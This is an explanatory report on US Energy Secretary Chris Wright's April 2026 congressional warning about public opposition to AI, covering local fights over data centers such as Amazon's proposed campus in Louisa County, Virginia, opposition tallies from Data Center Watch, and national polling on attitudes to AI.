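# Energy Secretary Chris Wright's April 2026 warning about public opposition to AI

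## What Wright told Congress in April 2026

On April 15, 2026, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a House of Representatives budget hearing that Americans were turning against artificial intelligence (AI), and that their opposition put efforts to build AI in the United States at risk. Wright was answering Rep. Marcy Kaptur, an Ohio Democrat, who had described anger in her region over data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI and other online services. "The country as a whole is going very negative on AI," Wright said, according to FedScoop's *Energy secretary sees ‘growing’ opposition to AI as ‘very real’ risk*. The risk he meant was that public hostility could halt construction and investment, rather than a danger from the technology itself, such as lost jobs or systems that escape human control.

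The exchange was mostly about land, power lines and electricity bills. Companies and utilities usually state a data center's size as the electric power it draws, in megawatts or, for the largest, gigawatts (thousands of megawatts). Hyperscalers are the companies that run data centers on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. A ratepayer is anyone who pays a regulated utility's electricity bill, especially households and small businesses. Much of the argument over data centers is about how much ratepayers end up paying for the power plants and lines that hyperscalers need.

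### The Energy Department's stake in AI

*Chris Wright faced a big test this week. Republicans say he passed* (Portuondo, 2026) describes Wright as a former natural gas company chief executive and one of President Donald Trump's main surrogates on energy. The department Wright has run since early 2025 has its own stake in whether data centers are built.

Some of those reasons concern electricity. The department shares responsibility for the health of the power grid, and in an emergency it can order a power plant to keep running past its planned retirement. Wright has used that power to keep several coal plants running, including two in Indiana that received orders in December 2025, as Reuters reported in *Lawmakers criticize US energy secretary for forcing coal plants to keep running* (2026). The department also lends money for power plants. At a second House hearing, on April 16, Rep. Rick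 Allen of Georgia cited a $26.5 billion loan to Southern Company and partner utilities, which he called the largest in the department's history. Wright replied that the loan would expand the electricity supply in Georgia and Alabama and support new factories and data centers there, according to Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid's memo *House Energy & Commerce Energy Subcommittee Hearing* (2026).

The department also has a scientific interest in AI. It oversees 17 national laboratories, which do work ranging from nuclear weapons to basic physics and house some of the country's largest computers. Wright had come to defend the department's $53.9 billion budget request for fiscal year 2027. According to Hill Heat's *Budget Hearing* (2026), the budget would also redirect $1.2 billion from the 2021 infrastructure law to support seven AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories.

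The laboratories are at the center of the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research. Rep. Chuck Fleischmann, the Tennessee Republican who chaired the April 15 hearing, said in his opening statement, *Fleischmann Remarks at Hearing on Department of Energy* (2026), that the effort was built on an AI platform that joins the laboratories with industry and draws on the department's supercomputers and quantum systems. Wright told the subcommittee that Genesis was the third large-scale mobilization of American scientific resources. He hoped it would speed up work on energy, health care, nuclear security and defense, and help turn diseases such as cancer into manageable conditions. Fleischmann wanted to be sure it would not take money from the department's basic research. Wright answered that Genesis would "supercharge" basic science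 and not replace it, though the same budget proposed to cut the department's Office of Science by $1.1 billion. In June, Democrats on the House Science Committee challenged the department's decisions on Genesis, as Zhang reported in *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing* (2026).

Genesis also ties the department directly to private data centers. Wright said on April 16 that the department had offered to help developers build if they could bring capital and computing power to the mission. Because he is recruiting developers, Wright has a practical reason to worry when towns turn them away.

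### The exchange with Kaptur

Kaptur represents Ohio's ninth district, in the northwest of the state, and is the senior Democrat on the Appropriations subcommittee for energy and water, which drafts the House version of the bill that funds Wright's department. The department typically receives about 80% of that bill's money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*. Her opening statement focused on prices, and she claimed that the cost of electricity in her part of Ohio had doubled. She raised AI much later, in the last exchange before Fleischmann adjourned the hearing.

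Kaptur told Wright that there were "more political signs against AI in our region than for candidates" in the coming elections. She did not know what form the backlash would take, "but I'm telling you it's coming". According to a summary of Wright's testimony by the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, Kaptur described township trustees, the elected officials who run Ohio's rural townships, watching large companies buy up large pieces of land. Residents feared that projects would "overpower" them and drive up their utility bills. She said the facilities draw so much electricity that they strain local grids and raise prices, and take land so quickly that each new purchase adds to the hostility toward AI.

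Kaptur urged Wright to steer data centers away from farmland and toward brownfields (abandoned or underused industrial land, often polluted) and old urban factory districts, where heavy power lines already exist. She suggested that the Energy Department might work with the Department of Housing and Urban Development on a mechanism for this. She also wanted a way to talk with local people about what data centers would mean for them.

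Wright agreed with her about old industrial sites, citing the data center planned for a former uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth in her state, Ohio. He also agreed about the backlash, calling the risk "very real" and saying opposition was "growing, particularly across rural America". He pointed to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary White House pledge from March in which technology companies promised to keep data center costs off other customers' bills.

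Wright's remarks about persuading the public drew attention afterwards. "We need to change the public perception of AI," he said, warning that without better marketing and communication "we're at risk". He said it would be "a loss to America if we stop this development and this investment". In the American Public Power Association's summary, the call for communication comes after the mention of the pledge, which suggests that Wright offered the two together, as a promise about costs and a better account of the benefits.

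Kaptur and Wright agreed on more than a Democrat and a Trump cabinet member usually do at a budget hearing, but Kaptur wanted local people to learn what a data center would do to their land and their bills, while Wright wanted the public to think better of AI. His answer did not satisfy her for long. On May 15, when the subcommittee met to amend its spending bill, she complained that new AI and data facilities were "causing energy and water prices to skyrocket for local ratepayers". She added in *Ranking Member Marcy Kaptur Statement at the Subcommittee Markup* (2026) that Congress had hardly held a hearing on the matter, although it was "radioactive" in her part of the country. Five days later, in *Ranking Member Marcy Kaptur Statement at the Full Committee Markup* (2026), she repeated the charge about prices and asked for "a fair energy cost structure" to help ratepayers.

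### The date and the sources

FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, reported that Wright spoke at a budget hearing on "Thursday", but the day was almost certainly Wednesday, because Kaptur sits on the panel that met that day. Wright testified on the same budget before two House committees that week. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) lists him as the witness before its energy and water subcommittee at 2 p.m. on Wednesday, April 15. *Hearing on "The Fiscal Year 2027 Department of Energy Budget"* (2026), published by the Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, lists the session of that committee's energy subcommittee at 10 a.m. on Thursday, April 16.

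Two memos by the lobbying firm Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, one for each day, support the earlier date. The Wednesday memo, *House Appropriations Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Subcommittee Budget Hearing* (2026), ends with the exchange with Kaptur, including Wright's agreement that the risk is very real and his mention of rural America. The Thursday memo has no question from Kaptur and no discussion of public opinion about AI. Its attendance list also omits her, but this proves little by itself. The list leaves out four other representatives whose questions the memo summarizes.

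These memos are rough paraphrases written for clients. The Wednesday memo at one point wrongly places Kaptur in Connecticut. A stray line above her opening statement introduces "a polished and corrected version of your transcript", so even the passages that look like her speech are not verbatim. The memo is good evidence of who raised which subject and in what order, but not of anyone's exact words. FedScoop is the best written source for those, because its reporter quoted both speakers directly. The American Public Power Association's summary adds detail about Kaptur's argument but doesn't distinguish between remarks from the two hearings. The broadcaster NTD posted video the same afternoon under the title *Energy Secretary Chris Wright Testifies During House Subcommittee Budget Hearing* (2026), so readers can check the wording against the recording.

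### A small part of a long hearing

Public opinion about AI took up very little of the afternoon. Wright was making his first formal appearance before Congress in nearly a year, about six weeks after the US war with Iran began. Gasoline had risen by more than a dollar a gallon since then, to a national average that Kaptur put at $4.12. Rep. Rosa DeLauro of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the full Appropriations Committee, pressed Wright on whether he had warned Trump beforehand what an attack would do to energy prices. Wright said that he had spoken with the president about Iran since his first day in the job, and that gasoline had cost about a dollar more under President Joe Biden. Portuondo and Tamborrino noted in *4 takeaways from Chris Wright's Capitol Hill appearance* (2026) that this comparison refers to the months after Russia invaded Ukraine.

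Canceled grants were the other main source of friction. Wright announced that the department had finished reviewing more than 2,200 funding awards, mostly from the Biden years, and had kept over 80% of them, some with changes. Democrats asked why the October 2025 cancellations, worth more than $7.5 billion, had affected states that voted for Kamala Harris. Wright insisted that politics had influenced only the timing of the announcement, not the evaluation of the projects. Government lawyers had already conceded in court that a project's location in a Democratic state influenced which grants were canceled.

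Electricity bills came up before Kaptur's closing question, but in a dispute over coal. Rep. Frank Mrvan, an Indiana Democrat, said it would cost a utility $100 million to bring back a coal plant in his district that Wright had ordered to stay open, and that his constituents would pay through their rates. Wright replied that the cost of blackouts was "immeasurable". Utility Dive, a trade publication for the power industry, led its report with this dispute and the canceled programs. Portuondo and Tamborrino's four takeaways were energy prices, canceled awards, solar power and permitting.

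Several members discussed AI that week without addressing public opinion of it. On Wednesday Rep. Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican, argued that the country needed more energy to supply data centers and compete with China. On Thursday Rep. Troy Balderson, an Ohio Republican, asked how the administration would win the AI race while protecting ratepayers, and Rep. Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, worried that grid operators could not forecast how much power data centers would need. Most of them treated AI as a source of demand that energy policy had to meet. Kaptur was unusual in treating the public's consent as something that could be lost.

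The memo and the association's summary both present Wright's remarks as a reply to Kaptur, who had introduced the word "backlash", so it would be a mistake to read them as a prepared statement of policy. His warning was less deliberate than the headline suggests, and possibly more candid, since he had little to gain by volunteering that the country disliked a technology his department was promoting.

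### Four separate claims

Wright's answer combined four claims that need different kinds of evidence. FedScoop, the memo and the association's summary do not show him citing a poll or statistic for any of them.

**Opinion is turning negative.** Wright spoke of the whole country and of AI in general, while Kaptur's evidence was the signs in one region, and most of her complaints were about data centers. People's views of AI and of data centers can differ. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may still fight a data center nearby, and someone who fears for a job may never have seen a data center. Testing the claim requires surveys that ask about AI and data centers separately. The surveys must be repeated over time, because a single poll cannot show whether opinion is "going" negative.

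**Opposition is growing most in rural areas.** Rural people may dislike AI more than city dwellers do, or their opinion may be worsening faster. Or the fights may happen in the countryside only because developers look for large, cheap plots there. Kaptur's story about township trustees fits this last explanation best. If that explanation is right, opposition would arise wherever developers build, and rural attitudes to AI would explain little of it.

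**Opposition could stop development.** Wright spoke conditionally here, of a loss "if we stop". FedScoop gave the claim some support by citing figures from the research project Data Center Watch on projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed. But a developer who loses in one county may build in another, so local defeats can increase for years while national construction also grows. The claim therefore also needs evidence about total construction.

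**Better communication is part of the remedy.** This assumes that some opponents have not heard about the benefits of AI or are wrong about its costs. Kaptur said her constituents objected to losing farmland and paying more for power. A better explanation could help if those objections rest on a mistake, but marketing will do little if they are accurate. Wright's mention of the pledge suggests he knew the message would need some money behind it. How much communication can achieve depends largely on whether a new data center makes its neighbors' electricity more expensive, which neither Wright nor Kaptur settled that afternoon.

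## How local opposition grew, 2024 to March 2026

By the time Wright gave his warning, Americans had been stopping data centers in their own towns for almost three years. In July 2023 the port authority of Cascade Locks, Oregon, canceled a $100 million project after voters recalled two officials who had supported it. In 2024 residents pressured developers to withdraw from Chesterton, Indiana, and from the suburbs west of Phoenix, and officials in Peculiar, Missouri, removed data centers from the town's zoning code. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* lists these cases, each of which was a dispute over a single site.

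Two years later, the opposition was national. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts 833 opposition groups in 49 states at the end of March 2026. By then, legislators in 14 states had proposed statewide moratoriums, which would temporarily stop the approval or construction of new data centers.

### How opponents stop a project

A developer starts by acquiring land, often through a company whose name does not reveal who will use the data center. Local zoning rules set what an owner may build where. If they already allow data centers on the site, the developer can build "by right", and no elected body votes on whether the project should go ahead. Otherwise the developer has to request a rezoning, a conditional use permit, or annexation, which brings the land inside a town's limits.

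Opponents can intervene when a developer needs local approval. Typically a planning commission holds a public hearing and makes a recommendation, and then the elected council or county board holds its own hearing and votes. Residents write letters, collect signatures and attend the hearings. Many developers withdraw before the final vote, which avoids a formal refusal and leaves them free to apply again later. In Hanover County, Virginia, the developer HHHunt wanted to rezone 468 acres from agricultural to light industrial use for a data center campus of ten buildings. Planners recommended denial on January 15, 2026, and the company withdrew within two weeks, as Virginia Business' *Developer withdraws Hanover data center campus proposal* (2026) reported.

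Natelli Investments dropped its annexation and rezoning requests for a 250-megawatt campus in Wake County, North Carolina, citing changes to the zoning ordinance. Residents had already protested and petitioned against the campus, according to *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026). Their opposition may also have contributed to the withdrawal.

Opponents can also keep fighting a project after its approval, since a data center still needs site plans, substations and power lines. After supervisors in Fairfax County, Virginia, gave a project initial approval in September 2024, its opponents turned to the transmission lines it required. In nearby Prince William County, groups filed at least three lawsuits against the Digital Gateway, a $24.7 billion plan by the developers QTS and Compass. They lost an early round in court in October 2024. Courts later voided the zoning approvals in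 a dispute over newspaper advertising, and Compass abandoned its part of the plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Giant Data Center Project in Virginia Upended by Clerical Error* (2026).

Some projects advanced despite local opposition. Construction of a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after residents voted against it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Communities are blocking billions in data centers*). In Henry County, Indiana, one commissioner voted for a data center even though more than 80% of the messages he received urged him to reject it, and the rezoning passed (Jackson and Totoni, 2026, *Big Tech’s PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents*).

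### Amazon's third campus in Louisa County, Virginia

Louisa is a county of forest and farmland about two hours' drive from Loudoun County, which has the largest concentration of data centers in the world. To attract the industry, Louisa's supervisors created a Technology Overlay District in spring 2023, where companies could build data centers by right, without a conditional use permit. That August they announced that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, would spend at least $11 billion on two campuses there. In 2024 they shrank the district and began to require a permit for any further project. "We went fishing and we landed two big fish," supervisor Duane Adams said of the earlier policy, according to News From The States' *Amazon pulls Louisa County data center proposal after strong resistance* (2025).

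AWS's third proposal was the first of its projects to need the permit. In mid-May 2025 the company applied to turn 1,370 acres of timberland, zoned for agriculture, into a campus with buildings totaling as much as 7.2 million square feet. The land belonged to a company owned by a former supervisor and two relatives. Purcell examined the application in *Amazon proposes 7.2 million square feet of data center buildings*, written for a newsletter on county government. AWS did not say how much power the campus would use, but the plan included seven substations. Substations at the company's other Louisa sites can typically deliver 300 megawatts each. At that rate the campus could have drawn 2.1 gigawatts, more than the two reactors at the county's North Anna nuclear plant produce.

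AWS said the campus would employ up to 864 people and bring in up to $144 million in gross tax revenue, TechTarget's *AWS tables Virginia data center after community pushback* reported. Both numbers appear to be scaled up from averages in a 2022 Mangum Economics study, which the application cited. The study estimated that every 250,000 square feet of data center directly creates 30 jobs and yields $4 million to $5 million a year in local taxes. The planned campus was 28.8 times that size, which gives exactly 864 jobs and $115 million to $144 million a year. Purcell could not tell whether the study's assumptions fitted Louisa, which had lowered its tax on data center equipment to attract AWS.

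About 100 residents came to a meeting with AWS on June 11. They feared noise, traffic, lower property values and a strained electrical grid, and one of them, Jennifer Davis, told the company's representatives to "take it somewhere else". The council of Mineral, a small town nearby, published its opposition the same month. Adams, who represented the area and had championed the first two campuses, promised at a town hall to vote no. "I work for you. I don't work for AWS," he said, according to Mountain Media News. AWS withdrew on July 23. Its attorney wrote that the company had "heard the community" at the June meeting and would "reevaluate" the project, Janney (2025) reported in *Amazon cancels data center in Louisa County*.

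The victory was narrow, because AWS kept building its other two campuses and another developer, EdgeCore, planned a 1.1-gigawatt campus in a county business park where it could build by right. In January 2026 AWS paid $72.45 million for 1,920 acres that included the site it had given up. That month the supervisors voted 7–0 to have the planning commission consider removing land from the overlay district (Sasser, 2026, *Supervisors continue data center discussion*). The commission put off its decision in February. On April 9, the week before Wright testified, it met in private for 45 minutes and then voted 5–2 to drop the public hearing on the change, which covered about 2,600 acres, including the withdrawn site. The vote left that site, which AWS still owned, in the district. The Central Virginian's *PC votes to not consider TOD removal* quoted no explanation for the vote.

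Residents in Louisa could stop the third campus because the 2024 rule gave them a hearing and gave Adams a vote to promise. They also disliked the first two campuses, and some said the supervisors had betrayed them by agreeing to those, but by then they had no permit decision left to contest.

### Complaints other than power bills

People in Louisa objected to much more than the cost of electricity, and the same objections come up across the country. The most visible is land use. The withdrawn campus would have covered about two square miles, and Louisa caps technology development within the overlay district at 3,266 acres, or one percent of the county's land. AWS replied that it would leave 889 of the campus's 1,370 acres as open space and keep its buildings at least 850 feet from the nearest home. Kaptur and Wright both favored old industrial sites instead, but building on one does not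 guarantee local support. Bisnow's *Amazon Dealt Setback In Plan For $6B Virginia Data Center Campus* reported that a newly elected board in King George County, Virginia, moved to renegotiate the deal for Amazon's $6 billion project, even though it was planned for the site of a closed power plant.

People worry most about water where everyone depends on one source. Louisa agreed to supply AWS's first two campuses with up to seven million gallons a day at peak demand. The water will come from a reservoir that also supplies drinking water to two towns and has a safe yield of 3.2 million gallons a day. County officials expect that peak only on the hottest days, and an average of about 575,000 gallons a day if AWS builds 25 buildings. In Botetourt County, also in Virginia, a planned Google campus would need two million gallons a day at first and perhaps eight million later (JoJack, 2026, *Google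 faces opposition to Botetourt data center*).

Companies respond to concerns about water use with company-wide totals and better equipment. Amazon disclosed that its data centers used 2.5 billion gallons of water in 2025, slightly less than the year before, according to Data Center World's *$130B in Blocked Projects, Federal Deregulation Push, and a Microsoft Shareholder Lawsuit*. That averages just under seven million gallons a day, about what the two Louisa campuses may take from one reservoir on their day of heaviest use, so a modest company total doesn't resolve local concerns. EdgeCore plans a closed-loop system that needs far less water. AWS defended evaporative cooling by saying that it uses less energy, so a town may have to choose between more demand on its water supply and more demand on the grid.

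Noise can be hard to fix once a building is running. In April 2022, neighbors in Great Oak, in Prince William County, reported noise from an AWS data center. AWS traced it to rooftop cooling equipment and tried shrouds, which cut the sound by about one decibel. It then spent 11 months refitting the fans and 14 months changing the louvers. After two and a half years, the noise was "better but not resolved", according to a presentation posted by Prince William County (2024). Louisa limited noise at the property line to 65 decibels by day and 60 at night, about the level of normal conversation. Sarah Parmelee of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, told residents that such limits suit loud parties better than a constant low hum (Purcell, *Community meeting highlights concerns about data center boom; News roundup*).

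Secrecy makes the other complaints worse, because residents cannot question a company they cannot identify. In Ohio, a Delaware company planning a $1 billion data center on 600 acres appeared to be a front for Meta, according to Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback*. (Hunterbrook has an investment affiliate, which it said held no position related to the story.) The industry has responded mainly with outreach. Virginia Connects, a nonprofit linked to the industry's lobbying group, the Data Center Coalition, spent about $700,000 in fiscal year 2024 on mailers, text messages and other publicity. The coalition calls this education, but Jackson and Totoni describe such nonprofits as front groups, many of which disclose little about their own funding and staff. That makes their outreach a poor answer to complaints about secrecy.

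Opponents often raise tax breaks and jobs together, since both concern what a county gets in return for hosting data centers. Louisa cut its tax rate on data center equipment from $1.90 to $1.25 per $100 of assessed value. It also taxes equipment on half its original cost when new and on 5% by the fifth year. The tax on $100 million of new servers is therefore $625,000 at first and $62,500 in year five, so the county's income from them depends on how often AWS replaces them. In Loudoun, data center taxes came in $60 million below forecast in 2021, when companies postponed replacing equipment.

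Louisa's finance director projected that, even with the discounts, the county would receive more than $36 million from AWS in fiscal year 2030, about a fifth of its 2025 operating budget. In April 2026 the supervisors cut the tax rate on cars, boats and other personal property by 15% and credited data centers for the cut, according to The Central Virginian's *Defending data center development* (2026).

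Jobs are a weaker selling point. Google expects about 1,000 construction jobs in Botetourt over two to three years, and its campuses of similar size employ about 400 people once they open (WSLS, 2026). A 515-acre campus in Charles City County, Virginia, would have created at most 100 full-time jobs (Janney, 2025, *Developer pulls out of massive Charles City County data center*). AWS presented the small workforce as an advantage because it would add little demand for schools and roads, though that benefits the county's budget more than residents who hoped for work.

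### From county boards to Congress

When the Louisa supervisors approved that tax cut, one of them, Toni Williams, saw little point in turning data centers away. If Louisa refused them, he said, Goochland or Hanover would take them and still need the electricity. Opponents can instead conclude from this that a county acting alone can only move a project, and that stopping it takes a state or federal rule.

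Opponents in Virginia began by seeking statewide rules through the Data Center Reform Coalition, which conservation groups and homeowners' associations formed in 2023. Parmelee said two of the 30 bills her organization supported in the 2025 session passed, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed both. Elsewhere, lawmakers began to question tax breaks, and their scrutiny contributed to the suspension of major projects in Minnesota and South Dakota, according to Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update*. In the first six weeks of 2026, state legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centers.

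The dispute reached Washington late in 2025. In November Senate Democrats blamed the administration's fast-tracking of data centers for "soaring electricity bills" and "increasing burdens on water supplies" in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In December more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on data center construction, as FedScoop noted in its report on Wright's testimony.

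The moratorium call went further than some local campaigners wanted. Savannah Walker, a Louisa native who works in the data center industry, helped lead the fight against AWS. She said "we have to have" data centers, but that there was "a time and a place" for them.

Opposition comes from both parties. Data Center Watch found that 55% of the politicians who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts by early 2025 were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. Large projects tend to be in Republican states, so this does not mean that Republicans are more hostile. Democrats were more likely to raise the environment, while Republicans were more likely to raise tax breaks and the strain on the grid.

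Supporters of the industry have argued that national organizations manufactured the backlash. Power the Future, an energy advocacy group, links the 230-group letter to the environmental organization Food & Water Watch and puts "local" in quotation marks when describing the opposition groups. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a large Utah project, has claimed that Chinese money is involved. Experts told Rogelberg that the opposition was organic and that there was little evidence of a Chinese connection.

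The events in Louisa also suggest that outsiders didn't start the movement. Parmelee, from an outside organization, spoke at a meeting in a Baptist church there, but two local groups had led the campaign and organized the meeting, and AWS had withdrawn the day before. National groups seem to have joined a movement that already existed, bringing money, lawyers and a demand for federal action.

### What Data Center Watch counts

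Most claims about the size of the opposition go back to Data Center Watch, a project of 10a Labs, a company that says it collects "intelligence" for "AI unicorns, Fortune 10 companies, and US tech leaders". Data Center Watch calls its research nonpartisan and sells it for $2,500 per quarterly report. It therefore has a commercial reason to present local opposition as a serious risk, though no obvious reason to take the opponents' side.

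Its researchers search local news, government filings, petitions and social media. They call a project blocked when local authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws because of local opposition. They call it delayed when a lawsuit, a longer review or a temporary refusal has set back its timetable but the developer still seeks approval. If a developer revives a blocked project, they reclassify it as delayed. They count a similar proposal on a different site nearby as a new project.

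The figures FedScoop cited, $18 billion in projects blocked and $46 billion delayed, come from the first report, which was researched from May 2024 to March 2025. They were more than a year old at the hearing, though FedScoop presented them as covering "the past two years". On November 14, 2025, Data Center Watch's *Briefing 11/14/2025* (2025) announced a much larger figure, $98 billion in projects blocked or delayed in a single quarter. The count for early 2026 came out in June, after Wright had testified.

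| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Combined value | Opposition groups at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| About two years to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion | 142 in 24 states |
| Late March to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | 188 |
| All of 2025 | 48 | at least $156 billion | 396 in 42 states |
| January to March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion | 833 in 49 states |

The total for 2025 is slightly uncertain because Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* gives both $152 billion and $156 billion. That total includes the second-quarter figure, so adding up the table's rows would count that quarter twice. Data Center Watch describes early 2026 as roughly matching the whole of 2025, but the first quarter of 2026 was about a sixth lower by value and more than 50% higher by number of projects. Compared with the second quarter of 2025, the value rose by a third while the number of projects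 almost quadrupled. The average value of a contested project therefore fell from about $4.9 billion to about $1.7 billion, although some projects have no published value. Opponents seem to have moved from a few giant campuses to many ordinary ones, and this spread is better evidence of growth than the dollar totals.

A few large projects dominate those totals. In the first report, one withdrawn project near Phoenix made up $14 billion of the $18 billion blocked, and three months later its developer, Tract, announced a similar one in the same area. The Digital Gateway in Prince William County accounted for more than half of the delayed value. The delayed list also included a project in Santa Clara, California, that was approved after a five-month delay. Its listed value, $79 million, was the purchase price of the property. The totals count the announced value of whole projects, so they overstate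 the investment that opponents prevented.

Data Center Watch warned that blaming delays on opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape", since permits, power supply and the market also matter. It found that opponents blocked or delayed 66% of the projects they protested in the second quarter of 2025, but that figure is based on only 30 projects and includes short delays.

The method probably also misses some cases, because a developer that quietly avoids a hostile county may leave no public record. The number of groups is even harder to interpret, since a group can be a few neighbors with an online petition or the local chapter of a national organization such as the Sierra Club. The first report covered only the 28 states where the largest US technology companies had projects of more than 50 megawatts planned or under way, so some of the later increase may reflect a wider search.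 The first report also described every project it counted, so outsiders can check it. For later periods, Data Center Watch sells the reports that contain the full project data.

Outright cancellations also rose in a separate tally that Lichtenberg gave without naming its source: six in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. But Lichtenberg estimated that blocked projects were worth only 8% to 20% of one year's capital spending by the largest companies, which were increasing that spending.

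### "Particularly across rural America"

Developers have certainly moved into the countryside. Miquel Vila, Data Center Watch's lead researcher, told Rogelberg that projects had spread beyond established markets such as Northern Virginia to rural communities, where residents have little experience of them and meetings become heated. In Virginia, developers have gone south for cheaper land and friendlier local governments, and the state created a grant fund to encourage AWS to build in rural areas. Officials there often need the revenue. In January 2026 Turner Lee (2026), in *Supporting rural communities amid the data center boom*, told a House subcommittee that investment in rural communities was declining even as money poured into AI. (Amazon, Google and Microsoft are donors to her employer, the Brookings Institution.)

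The early opposition, however, was not especially rural. Nine of the 16 projects in Data Center Watch's first report were in Virginia, several of them in the suburbs of Washington and Richmond, and others were in Fort Worth, Texas, and Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley. Of the 142 groups it had found by March 2025, 42 were campaigning in Virginia. OPB's *Virginia is for … data centers?* (2025) reported that hundreds of residents in Chesapeake, Virginia, asked local leaders to reject a data center. Rural objections also do not always prevail. Goochland County, with about 28,000 people, approved its own technology overlay district after hours of complaints from residents, according to Royal Examiner's *Goochland Approves Tech Overlay District After Hours of Resident Backlash*.

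Wright was probably right that opposition was growing in rural America, because new projects were arriving there and the number of opposition groups was rising almost everywhere. The word "particularly" is harder to support, because Data Center Watch's public totals are national or by state and do not separate rural places from suburban and urban ones. A fair comparison would also need the number of projects developers proposed in each kind of place, since rural areas could have more opposition just because developers chose more sites there.

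## What polls show about American opinion of AI

Several pollsters asked the same questions before and after Wright said that the country was "going very negative on AI", and the trends they found differ by subject. Americans turned sharply against data centers between early 2025 and the fall of 2026. Their opinion of AI itself worsened in the year before the hearing and then mostly held steady. Both before and after Wright spoke, majorities thought AI was moving too fast.

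### How much weight a poll can bear

The most reliable pollsters recruit people by dialing random phone numbers or mailing invitations to random addresses. Many cheaper polls use opt-in panels, which anyone can join online. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026), published on the website Our World in Data, compares five surveys and leaves out opt-in panels because they can badly mislead. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed. Opt-in polls can still help to measure change, because an error that stays the same from one poll to the next cancels out when they are compared.

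Random samples have a margin of error too. If a share p of n people give some answer, the margin at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It is widest when p is one half, at about 3 percentage points for 1,000 people and about 7 for 200. A poll of 1,000 people therefore measures national opinion fairly well, but it may include only about 200 rural residents, too few to measure rural opinion well. The difference between two groups of 200 has a margin of about 10 points. Pollsters also weight their samples to match the population, which usually makes the margins wider.

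### Opinion of AI itself

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) puts the "more concerned" share at 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. In the latest survey, of 3,488 adults on June 22–28, 2026, 52% were more concerned, 37% felt both equally and 9% were more excited. By this measure, the country had turned against AI by 2023, and opinion was no longer shifting when Wright testified.

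Other pollsters found a more recent shift against AI, so Wright had some basis for saying that opinion was getting worse. In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Quinnipiac conducted the second poll by telephone with 1,397 adults on March 19–23, about three weeks before the hearing. Bentley University and Gallup surveyed 3,270 adults on May 4–11. Semafor reported that nearly four in ten said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, and that the increase followed two years of improving attitudes.

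After the hearing, the shift in opinion seems to have slowed or stopped. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, put the "more harm" share at 53% and the "more good" share at 34%, little changed from March. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 39% of 1,320 adult citizens surveyed from June 16 to July 19 expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 42% in February and March. That difference is within the margin of error.

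One series, from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, does show a large fall. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reported that 49% of Americans viewed AI favorably and 41% unfavorably in December 2025, compared with 42% and 51% in September 2026. This need not contradict Annenberg or Quinnipiac, because their baselines are from February and March and some of Navigator's fall may have happened in the first weeks of 2026.

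Whether opinion is "very" negative depends on how the question is worded. All five surveys that Roser compared found more people negative than positive about AI, but many people choose a middle answer when pollsters offer one. In both the Pew and the Bentley-Gallup surveys, only 9% chose the positive answer. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos offered no middle answer when they asked 2,545 adults on October 9–13 whether AI was good or bad for society. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57% called it bad and 42% good, including 17% who chose "extremely bad" and 2% who chose "extremely good". Respondents split 50% to 49% on whether AI was good or bad for them personally.

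Answers to questions about the worst outcomes depend even more on wording. Quinnipiac found in September that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When ABC News and its partners asked about specific risks, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs.

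### Whether AI is moving too fast

Most Americans already wanted AI to develop more slowly before the hearing. In January 2026, six in ten registered voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of adults surveyed on February 17–23 said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow, and 16% were not sure.

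The AP-NORC Center, a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults on September 24–28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI is developing too quickly, a quarter said the pace is about right, and 8% said it is too slow. The margin of error was 2.9 points, compared with 2.1 for a simple random sample of that size.

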